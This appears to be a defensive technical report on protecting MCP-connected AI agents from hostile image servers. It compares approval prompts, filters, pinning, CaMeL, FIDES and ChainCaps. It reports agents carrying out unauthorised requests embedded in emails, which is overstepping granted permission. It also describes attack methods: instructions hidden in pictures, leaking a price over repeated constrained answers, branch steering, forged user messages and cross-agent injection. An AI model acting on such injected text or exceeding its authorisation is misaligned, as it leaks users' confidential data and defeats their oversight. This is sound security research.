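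The maintainers also said that hints can be false, don't enforce anything, and don't help a model resist prompt injection. A hint on one tool also can't show how dangerous that tool becomes when used with others. An interest group is considering additions such as labels on tool results, according to its April 2026 charter on the Model Context Protocol site, but it can only make recommendations.

A server's warning about its own tool is more believable than its assurance that the tool is safe, because a dishonest server gains little by calling its tool destructive. Hosts can therefore act on any server's hint that a tool needs more caution, and ignore hints that a tool needs less unless they have another reason to trust the server's operator.

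### Showing the exact arguments

An approval prompt can catch a leak only if it shows the leak. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
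|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Seeing the exact arguments would reveal a launch price in an image prompt, but it helps less when the danger comes from an earlier step. In one of the study's examples, the user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals but not raw invoice rows. The agent copies the raw rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine. A request to upload `fern-layout.png` would look just as harmless if the model had earlier pasted the price list into the picture.

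The fourth prompt would show that connection. Its advantage over the full log is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points in its favour, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The prompt also needs software that tracks where each file came from. In a separate test, the researchers' tracker detected 89.2% of violations, and the user would get no warning of the rest.

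### Do people read the prompts?

The main objection to approval prompts is that people accept them by habit. Anthropic reports that users of its programming assistant approve 97% of permission prompts (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). On its own, that figure is weak evidence of habit, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

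The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing prompts with an automated check, but these facts don't easily explain such a low refusal rate. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the plainest prompt, but reviewing requests was their whole task and half the requests were unsafe. In a real job, dangerous requests are rare and interrupt other work, so Anthropic's figure is probably closer to the refusal rate in ordinary use.

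Many people also switch approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) points out that an "Always Allow" button is risky because it approves a tool whatever its arguments. An employee who clicks it to generate a harmless poster has also approved sending the model a later prompt that includes the launch price.

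### Keeping prompts for costly or irreversible steps

One response is to ask for approval less often, and only when a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests stronger warnings for steps that are hard to reverse. It also observes that agents try another route after a refusal, so a host may need to block the outcome as well as the individual call.

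Anthropic's data gives this reply some support. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many of those plans because they were poor rather than dangerous, but they were evidently reading them. The fall from 17% to 5% during the experiment also suggests that fewer prompts would help. But even 17% is low, so the remaining prompts would need to be clearer too.

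Something else then has to handle the steps that no longer trigger a prompt:

- **A sandbox** limits what the agent can reach. Anthropic says this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).
- **Narrower permissions** let the user approve one folder or recipient instead of a whole tool. Li, Khabra and colleagues' version allowed 98.3% of harmless calls automatically and caught 99.4% of calls that exceeded the user's permission. However, they designed it for agents that overreach and excluded malicious servers from their tests.
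- **An automated check** reviews each call in place of the user. Anthropic's blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, and the company began making it the default in most Claude apps on several plans in late October 2026.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of these misses, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. It could make the same mistake with a launch price in an image prompt, because the user did ask that server for a poster.

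For the kettle company, a sensible host would ask for approval before it uploads a file, overwrites a picture or starts a job above a set spending limit, and would allow requests for ordinary pictures without asking. The host also has to treat sending private information as irreversible, even in a request that costs a few cents, because the company can't take back a confidential kettle price once it has been sent.

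### Does a referral count as a detection?

Some filters block obvious attacks, allow obviously harmless requests and refer the rest to a person. The published results can be misleading about how much work this leaves. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, checked every decision made by CASCADE, a filter they had built themselves. CASCADE combines fixed rules with a comparison against known examples, and can also consult a language model. Without the language model, a single run on 5,000 samples gave two very different sets of results:

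| What counts as a detection | Attacks detected | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking or referring | 94.77% | 11.70% |
| Blocking only | 0.80% | 1.51% |

CASCADE blocked 51 samples and referred 3,424 (68.5% of the total) to a person. Ordinary use would produce fewer referrals, because 3,479 of the samples were attacks. CASCADE referred about 10% of the harmless samples.

The higher detection rate holds only if the person refuses every attack referred to them. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of the referred attacks, as in Anthropic's experiment, the filter and reviewers together would stop about 14% of all attacks. The two studies involved different tasks, so this is only an illustration of how much a filter's detection rate can depend on the reviewer.

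Adding the language model cut referrals to 38.6% of requests, mostly by blocking attacks outright. The rates that count referrals as detections didn't change, so they don't reflect the large drop in the reviewers' workload.

The samples also made the task too easy. About two-thirds placed a text inside one of five fixed frames, and the frame alone showed whether the sample was an attack. A rule based only on the frame detected 72.84% of attacks with no false alarms. On distinct texts without frames, CASCADE flagged 85.84% of attacks and 21.13% of harmless requests.

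The records also showed that the software didn't run as its documentation described. A component meant to inspect outputs was reading the start of the input instead, and it blocked all 23 of the harmless requests that the software stopped without using the language model. One was a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

The researchers recommend that developers publish how many requests a filter allows, blocks and refers to a person. A company choosing a filter should also ask what share of the company's ordinary requests it would refer.

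### Pinning and approval after a change

Pinning addresses the rug pull. When the user approves a tool, the host stores a fingerprint of its name, description, schema and annotations. The host compares every new copy of the definition with this fingerprint and, if anything differs, blocks the tool until the user approves it again. The NSA warns that many servers can change after approval without asking for new consent.

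The host has to make this comparison itself. Under the specification, servers that offer change notifications should send them to subscribed clients, but a malicious server can withhold them. Kraishan also recommends pinning the server's host name and the fingerprint of its software package, which would reveal if the server moved to another company's machine.

Pinning preserves a description that was poisoned from the start, and it can't detect new behaviour behind an unchanged definition. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly tested tools on 16 servers. From the 22nd day onward, seven tools responded differently than they had at the start, although no server's recorded version had changed.

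*ProbeID* also tested a check on the tools' behaviour. In a simulated rug pull, the check reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%, but also refused some calls. This check would be harder to apply to an image generator, which can produce a different picture each time from the same prompt. It would have to tolerate normal variation, so it could miss a malicious change that stayed within that range.

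Frequent updates make pinning tiresome for users. In Kraishan's census, the median gap between changed versions was one day. If tool definitions change nearly that often, users will soon approve the changes by habit too. A host can help by highlighting only the words that changed, so that a new sentence about pricing files stands out from a corrected spelling.

### Logs and the NSA's recommendations

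Logs help only after something has happened. If the host records each exact prompt, the kettle company can find out whether its launch price leaked and which server received it. If the host also records a fingerprint of each returned file, the company can check whether someone later replaced a linked poster. But the logs contain confidential prompts, so the company has to protect them and decide when to delete them.

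Logging is one of nine recommendations that the NSA published in May 2026. All of them can apply to media servers:

| Recommendation | Use with a media server |
|---|---|
| Choose supported projects | Avoid abandoned servers, and audit the code of new ones |
| Separate trust zones | Keep unreleased product files away from outside generators |
| Validate inputs | Check file paths, web addresses, formats and sizes |
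| Restrict and sandbox tools | Isolate programs that open or convert media files |
| Sign and verify messages | Detect prompts or results that someone altered in transit |
| Filter and monitor outputs | Inspect notes, links and files before the calling model receives them |
| Keep detailed logs | Record prompts, identities and file fingerprints |
| Track and patch flaws | Update the server and its media libraries |
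| Scan the network | Find forgotten generators that anyone can use |

Input checks and sandboxing matter most for the flaws already found in media servers, such as tools that open any file path. Output filtering is also important, but the NSA's examples, which include length limits and keyword scans, are designed for text and would miss an instruction drawn in a poster unless the filter could read images.

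The NSA also recommends a local MCP server for private data. For media, this helps only if the generator is local too, and the one ElevenLabs' server calls is not.

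## Can the system be built so that a hostile generator cannot steer it?

A safer design assumes that the image server will sometimes fool a model, and limits what the fooled model can do. A warning in the model's context can't enforce that limit, because other text can lead the model to ignore it. Han calls such warnings a soft gate that can't replace permissions or sandboxing. The designs below enforce most of the limit in ordinary software, which doesn't take instructions from text in a poster.

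### Handling a picture without seeing it

The host can keep the returned poster in its own storage and give the calling model only a name for it, such as `#picture_1`. To email the poster, the model writes that name as the attachment, and the host replaces the name with the file. Programmers call this passing by reference. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that treats every tool result this way. Text in the picture can't change the agent's plan, because the model that plans never receives the picture.

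The host has to hide the whole result from the model, since a note or an error message can carry the same instructions as the picture. It also has to choose the name the model uses for the result, because the image server's own handle, `img_7c1e`, is an ordinary string that a hostile server could replace with instructions. The host can store the server's handle with the hidden picture and insert it when the model asks for an edit.

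The calling model then can't notice that the lettering reads "Kettel", or shorten a prompt after the server rejects it. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls works whatever the data is. Making a poster and sending it to a named colleague is data-independent, so passing by reference handles it well. When the poster has to be revised until it looks right, the next step depends on how each version looks, so the employee has to look at each one and describe the faults.

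Passing by reference also leaves the tool description in the model's context, and Costa and colleagues assume that descriptions are trustworthy. The kettle company could write its own definition of `generate_image`, including the input names, and have the host show the model that version, but somebody would have to update it whenever the server changed. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) proposes a method that takes less work, in which a quarantined agent with no permission to call tools inspects each description at registration and each result after a call. But this relies on a model to recognise hostile text, so it can't guarantee that none gets through.

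### A viewer that can only choose from a list

A second model can look at the poster for the calling model. Simon Willison proposed this dual-LLM pattern in April 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted material, which goes instead to a quarantined model with no tools.

If the quarantined model could answer in free text, it might repeat the poster's instructions to the calling model. The host can prevent this by accepting only answers from a list that the calling model wrote before the picture arrived:

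```python
poster = generate_image(APPROVED_PROMPT)

for attempt in range(3):
    answer = viewer(poster, choices=["good", "misspelt", "wrong colour", "unusable"])
    if answer == "misspelt":
        poster = edit_image(poster, 'Correct the lettering to "The Fern Kettle".')
    elif answer == "wrong colour":
        poster = edit_image(poster, "Make the kettle matt green.")
    else:
        break

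show_user(poster)
```

This program restores some of the ability to revise, but only for the two faults that the calling model anticipated.

A list of *k* answers limits how much information the picture can pass to the calling model. Since *n* bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ answers, one answer conveys at most log₂ *k* bits, which is 2 bits for the four answers here. A free-text note of 100 letters and spaces can convey about 475 bits (100 × log₂ 27), enough for a detailed instruction.

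The limit applies to each look, so a viewer with private data can leak it over repeated looks. Suppose the company lets the viewer read the price list to check prices on posters. A hostile picture could contain an instruction to answer "misspelt" if the launch price is above $64 and "wrong colour" otherwise. The correction sent to the server would then reveal which is true. A whole-dollar price between $1 and $128 has 2⁷ possible values, so seven rounds would be enough to find it. The program above stops after three rounds, and a viewer that never sees the price list can't reveal it.

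A wrong answer can also do harm directly. If the program published every poster that the viewer called "good", a hostile picture would need to change only one answer to get a misleading poster published. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering, because the attacker picks among branches already in the plan. They tested an agent that operates a computer by following a prewritten program and uses a quarantined vision model to look at the screen. The agent clicked on an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice. In another attack, altered pixels in an advertisement made the vision model return the wrong place to click. Having a second model check the first didn't reliably stop either attack.

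The agent also became much less capable. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without protection, the protected agent completed 28.4% on the first attempt and 56.9% within five attempts. The loss should be smaller for a poster, because its likely faults are easier to list in advance than everything that might appear on a computer screen.

### Withdrawing tools before the picture arrives

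The host can also restrict the calling model's actions based on what the model has read. The simplest such rule is a fence, which permanently removes dangerous tools when untrusted material first arrives.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that a fence works for agents that fix their plan in advance, if each injection triggers only one call. The proof compares the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys hostile text. With the fence in place, an attacker learns nothing from the real agent that it couldn't learn from the imaginary one.

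An agent has to lock its sending tool before it reads a hostile email. If it reads the email, then a secret, and only then locks the tool, the injection in the email can send the secret before the lock takes effect. Locking the tool between the two reads protects that secret, but the injection can still expose whatever the agent already had in memory.

For the kettle company, this means switching off the file and email tools before the first picture arrives, so the agent can't email the finished poster. The proof also doesn't apply to tools whose replies depend on the request, which include every image generator. A hostile image server receives the prompt before it replies, so it could use what the prompt reveals to tailor the attack.

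### CaMeL fixes the plan first

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets an agent keep its tools by planning before it reads anything untrusted. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool definitions, and writes a program much like the one above.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores tool results in variables that the planning model never sees.
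3. When a step requires reading untrusted content, the interpreter sends that content to a quarantined model without tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and which earlier values it depends on.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the inputs against a security policy and blocks forbidden combinations.

The first three steps protect the sequence of actions. If the poster contains a written instruction to fetch the price list, the instruction has no effect, because no line of the program opens that file. The last two steps protect data that the program uses. Suppose the employee also wants the poster and the launch price sent to the sales manager. The program then has to open the price list, but a policy can allow the price to go to the manager and prevent it from reaching `generate_image`.

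Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents, with 949 attack cases for each of five models. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% when every agent used it. For GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable model, it fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. The researchers switched off the security policies, so these figures reflect only the first three steps. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the test can't show whether CaMeL would help protect that model.

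On a separate set of 112 multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code for results it hasn't seen. The researchers had to add a full description of every tool's output format, and the kettle company would have to do the same for an image server that didn't publish one.

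CaMeL's guarantee also depends on the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL uses a restricted form of Python, and that features such as error handling make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

### FIDES labels every piece of data

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. It therefore needs a way to decide what the planning model may see as the work goes on:

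1. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other lists who may read the data.
2. When data from two sources is combined, the stricter label applies. The result is untrusted if either source is, and only people who may read both sources may read it.
3. If a tool result has a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES hides the result in a variable. Otherwise the planning model sees it directly.
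4. The planning model can ask a quarantined model about a hidden variable, or open the variable itself. If it opens one, the whole conversation takes on the stricter label.
5. Before each tool call, FIDES checks that no consequential action depends on untrusted data and that data goes only to permitted readers.

The kettle company could list the image server's operator as a permitted reader of the approved photograph, but not of the price list. A prompt based on both would have a label that excludes the operator, so FIDES would block the call. If the planning model opened the returned picture, FIDES would label the conversation untrusted and stop the model from sending email.

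Labels can also record the form of an answer. A policy might accept a yes or no from an untrusted picture but refuse a sentence from it. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the version they tested because most of the test tasks didn't need it.

They tested several setups with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks:

| Setup | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
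|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| All results passed by reference, no checks | 47.5% | 43.0% | 57.4% | 38.1% | 0 |
| FIDES without checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The percentages are the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking. Averaged over the four areas, the ordinary agent completed 84% and FIDES with checks completed 50%. The ordinary agent with the same checks completed 42%, so the hidden variables recovered some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16.

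The zero in the last row depends on correct labels. The researchers marked as untrusted exactly the kinds of data that AgentDojo's attacks used, but a real company can't know in advance which kinds attackers will use. Labeling is easier for an image server, because the company can mark everything the server returns as untrusted.

FIDES also tracks only direct flows of data. If an agent sends one prompt when the launch price is high and a different one when it is low, the server can learn something about the price from a prompt that doesn't contain it. The viewer's coded corrections would exploit the same gap.

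Labels have an advantage over filters that search for instructions, because false data can steer an agent without containing any instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used false data to make web agents click where an attacker wanted and to run an attacker's code through Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A label based on the source would apply to such data regardless of its content.

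### What has followed since 2025

Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) that it had added FIDES to its Agent Framework, so companies can now use it outside the laboratory. FIDES can be expensive to run, though. In Foerster and colleagues' computer tasks, a version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent because it sent the planning model the full history at every step. The version based on CaMeL used 1.88 times as many.

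Newer systems try to track influence more precisely. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), NeuroTaint follows untrusted data through ordinary software and language models, and Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources have influenced a call's sensitive inputs. More precise tracking should allow more legitimate work, but *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists relaxing labels safely as an open problem. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands argue that neither CaMeL nor FIDES gives a sound guarantee for agents that write and run arbitrary code.

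Some early evidence suggests that limits outside the model hold up better than defences inside it against attackers who adapt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one defence outside the model, and attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time when adapted and 4.2% when not. For defences inside the model, the paper cites earlier work in which adapted attacks raised the success rate from near zero to more than 90%. However, the new test was very small and didn't include CaMeL. The paper also mentions a separate evaluation in which CaMeL and similar systems blocked too much legitimate work in realistic tasks.

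### ChainCaps shrinks permissions along the way

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit in a proxy, a program that sits between the host and its MCP servers and can block calls. The calling model and the servers need no changes.

The proxy gives each piece of data a budget, which is the set of places where the data may still go. When a tool combines several inputs, the result gets only the permissions that every input has and that the tool may pass on:

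*B*(result) = *Pass*(tool) ∩ *B*(input 1) ∩ *B*(input 2) ∩ …

The symbol ∩ means "what these sets have in common". If the tool itself adds no restrictions, the kettle company's budgets might look like this:

| Data | Show to the employee | Email to colleagues | Send to the image server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved photograph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Price list | Yes | Yes | No |
| Text based on both | Yes | Yes | No |

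Summarising or translating the text can't restore the missing permission, because intersecting sets of permissions never adds one. The user can still allow a specific exception, which the proxy accepts once.

The proxy can't detect which parts of the model's context went into a prompt, so it assumes the model used everything. Once the model has read the price list, the proxy blocks even a poster prompt that doesn't mention prices. The system wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult but harmless tasks. Resetting the budget between tasks cut this to 20%, so the employee should make the poster in a fresh session.

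Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones. Attacks succeeded in 25% to 68% of cases without the proxy, depending on the model, and in 0% to 4.8% with it. Between 96% and 100% of the harmless tasks still worked. Most of the remaining failures involved data moving where the proxy couldn't monitor it, for example inside a script that the agent ran later.

These results depend on manifests, the files that state what each tool reads and where its output may go. In a separate test, manifests written by experts blocked every attack, while those written by people without guidance blocked 27.3% and let only half of the harmless tasks finish. Jiang and colleagues also exclude malicious servers from their guarantee. A hostile operator could describe the image server's tool as a harmless local converter, so the kettle company has to write that server's manifest itself.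 With an accurate manifest, the proxy can still stop the price list from reaching a hostile server, but it can't control what the server does with the data it receives.

A good average blocking rate can hide a dangerous gap. Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, points out that one wrong manifest entry is enough to open a route out. If a company makes *M* independent decisions about confidential sources and gets each wrong with probability *p*, the chance of at least one opening is:

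1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*M*</sup>

At an error rate of 8%, the manifests block 92% of attacks on average, regardless of the number of tools. But the chance that they leave at least one opening is 22% with three confidential sources and over 99% with 60.

Real errors tend to cluster, because an author who misjudges one source often misjudges others. Karunanithi estimated that a set of 200 tools with 60 confidential sources behaves more like five independent decisions than 60, which would put the chance of an opening at about 35%. When 15 language models wrote manifests for 114 real MCP tools, the manifests blocked 89% of attacks on average, but nine of the 15 models left at least one route open. In a smaller test, the three most advanced models gave no confidential source too much permission once they had the company's policy, so writing manifests may become less of a problem.

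### Splitting the job between agents

Another approach is to divide the work among agents so that none has all three parts of the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. At the kettle company, a records agent could have access to the file server and a design agent to the image server.

Combining servers that are each safe alone can make an unsafe system. Here, the file server supplies the private data and the image server supplies the other two parts, so each is acceptable alone but not together. Splitting them between two agents helps only if the agents can't pass the missing parts to each other. If the records agent can write freely to the design agent, its message can include the launch price. If the design agent can write back, its reply can include the image server's instructions.

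Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this can happen even when every agent uses CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a hidden instruction to email them to an outside address. CaMeL kept that text away from the planning models of the first two agents. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the request as its user's instructions. The third agent sent the Slack message and also emailed the data to the attacker.

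They then proved that this weakness is general. If a system has more than one agent, at least one tool that returns untrusted data, and agents flexible enough to use one tool's result in a request to another, then some user request will let untrusted data change an agent's plan. The proof doesn't show that every request is dangerous, and in their tests fewer than 1% of attacks got through this way.

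Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into a trusted instruction and a set of variables that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This stopped the remaining attacks but lowered completion of the professional tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

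The kettle company can get much of the same benefit without a special protocol by handling the poster in a separate conversation. The finished poster must go straight to the employee, not through the records agent, and the employee must put any facts the poster needs into the brief.

### Will agents always fall for some injections?

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that separating instructions from data can't solve the whole problem, because whether an action is appropriate often depends on facts that arrive in untrusted data. If an email says that a department head has approved a refund, the agent should issue it only if the claim is true. An agent that ignores all such claims will also ignore genuine approvals.

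Their formal argument uses two situations that the agent cannot tell apart. Suppose the image server returns a note saying that the marketing manager has approved printing the launch price on the poster. In the first situation the manager has approved it, and in the second the server's operator is lying.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent sends the price after reading the note. The agent's input is the same in both situations, so *p* is too. The agent wrongly withholds the price in the first situation with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly sends it in the second with probability *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. More training can shift error from one situation to the other but can't reduce the total.

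The proof assumes that such a pair of situations exists, that an attacker can create the second one, and that people agree on which action is appropriate in each. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't show such pairs exist in every system. Reliable verification removes the problem. For example, if the manager records approvals in a system that outsiders can't alter, the agent can check it and tell the two situations apart. The "always" in the title is therefore stronger than the theorem, although Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect more independent agents to face more claims they can't check.

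In their experiments, the user of an email assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 hadn't authorised it to send anything. Ordinary emails falsely claiming that it had permission made it send a message in 0.67% of cases. When another model rewrote the emails, with up to 45 attempts per case, the rate rose to 96.7%. The most common trick was to include a forged earlier message from the user. The test favoured the attacker, because the attacker knew the assistant's instructions and the assistant couldn't check whether the user had really written the earlier message.

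Agents also extended permission from one task to another even when there was no attacker. When a colleague's email contained both an authorised request and an unauthorised one to contact an outsider, GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 34%. Stating plainly that outside messages needed approval reduced these rates to 12% and zero. The marketing employee could likewise state at the start that nothing from the price list may go to the image server.

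The argument is compatible with all the designs above, but it implies that they involve a trade-off. A policy that never sends the launch price to the image server sets *p* to zero, so no approval, false or genuine, has any effect. This is a minor drawback for an image server, because the employee can add an approved price to the finished poster by hand. It would be much more serious for an assistant that handles refunds, whose job is to act on other people's claims.

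### What each design stops and what it costs

The table assumes that the company has set up each design correctly. For CaMeL and FIDES, that includes switching on the security policies.

| Design | Instructions in a returned picture or note | Instructions in the tool description | Launch price in an image prompt | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing by reference | Can't reach the calling model | Not stopped | Not stopped if the model has read the price | The model can't check or describe the picture |
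| Viewer with a fixed list | Can change only the answer, by at most log₂ *k* bits per look | Not stopped | Not stopped | Help with faults that aren't on the list |
| Fence | Can't trigger the withdrawn tools | Not stopped if the model reads the description first | Not stopped if the model read the price before the fence | Emailing the finished poster |
| CaMeL | Can't add steps, but can affect choices in the plan | Can distort the plan, but the policy still limits where data goes | Blocked | Tasks whose steps the model can't plan in advance |
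| FIDES | Can't trigger actions that the policy reserves for trusted data | Can distort the plan, but the policy still limits where data goes | Blocked | Many tasks that require acting on untrusted content |
| ChainCaps | Can steer the model, but can't widen where data may go | The same limit applies | Blocked | Harmless image requests after the model has read private files |
| Separate agents | Reach only the design agent | Reach only the design agent | Blocked if the brief leaves the price out | Automatic use of company documents |
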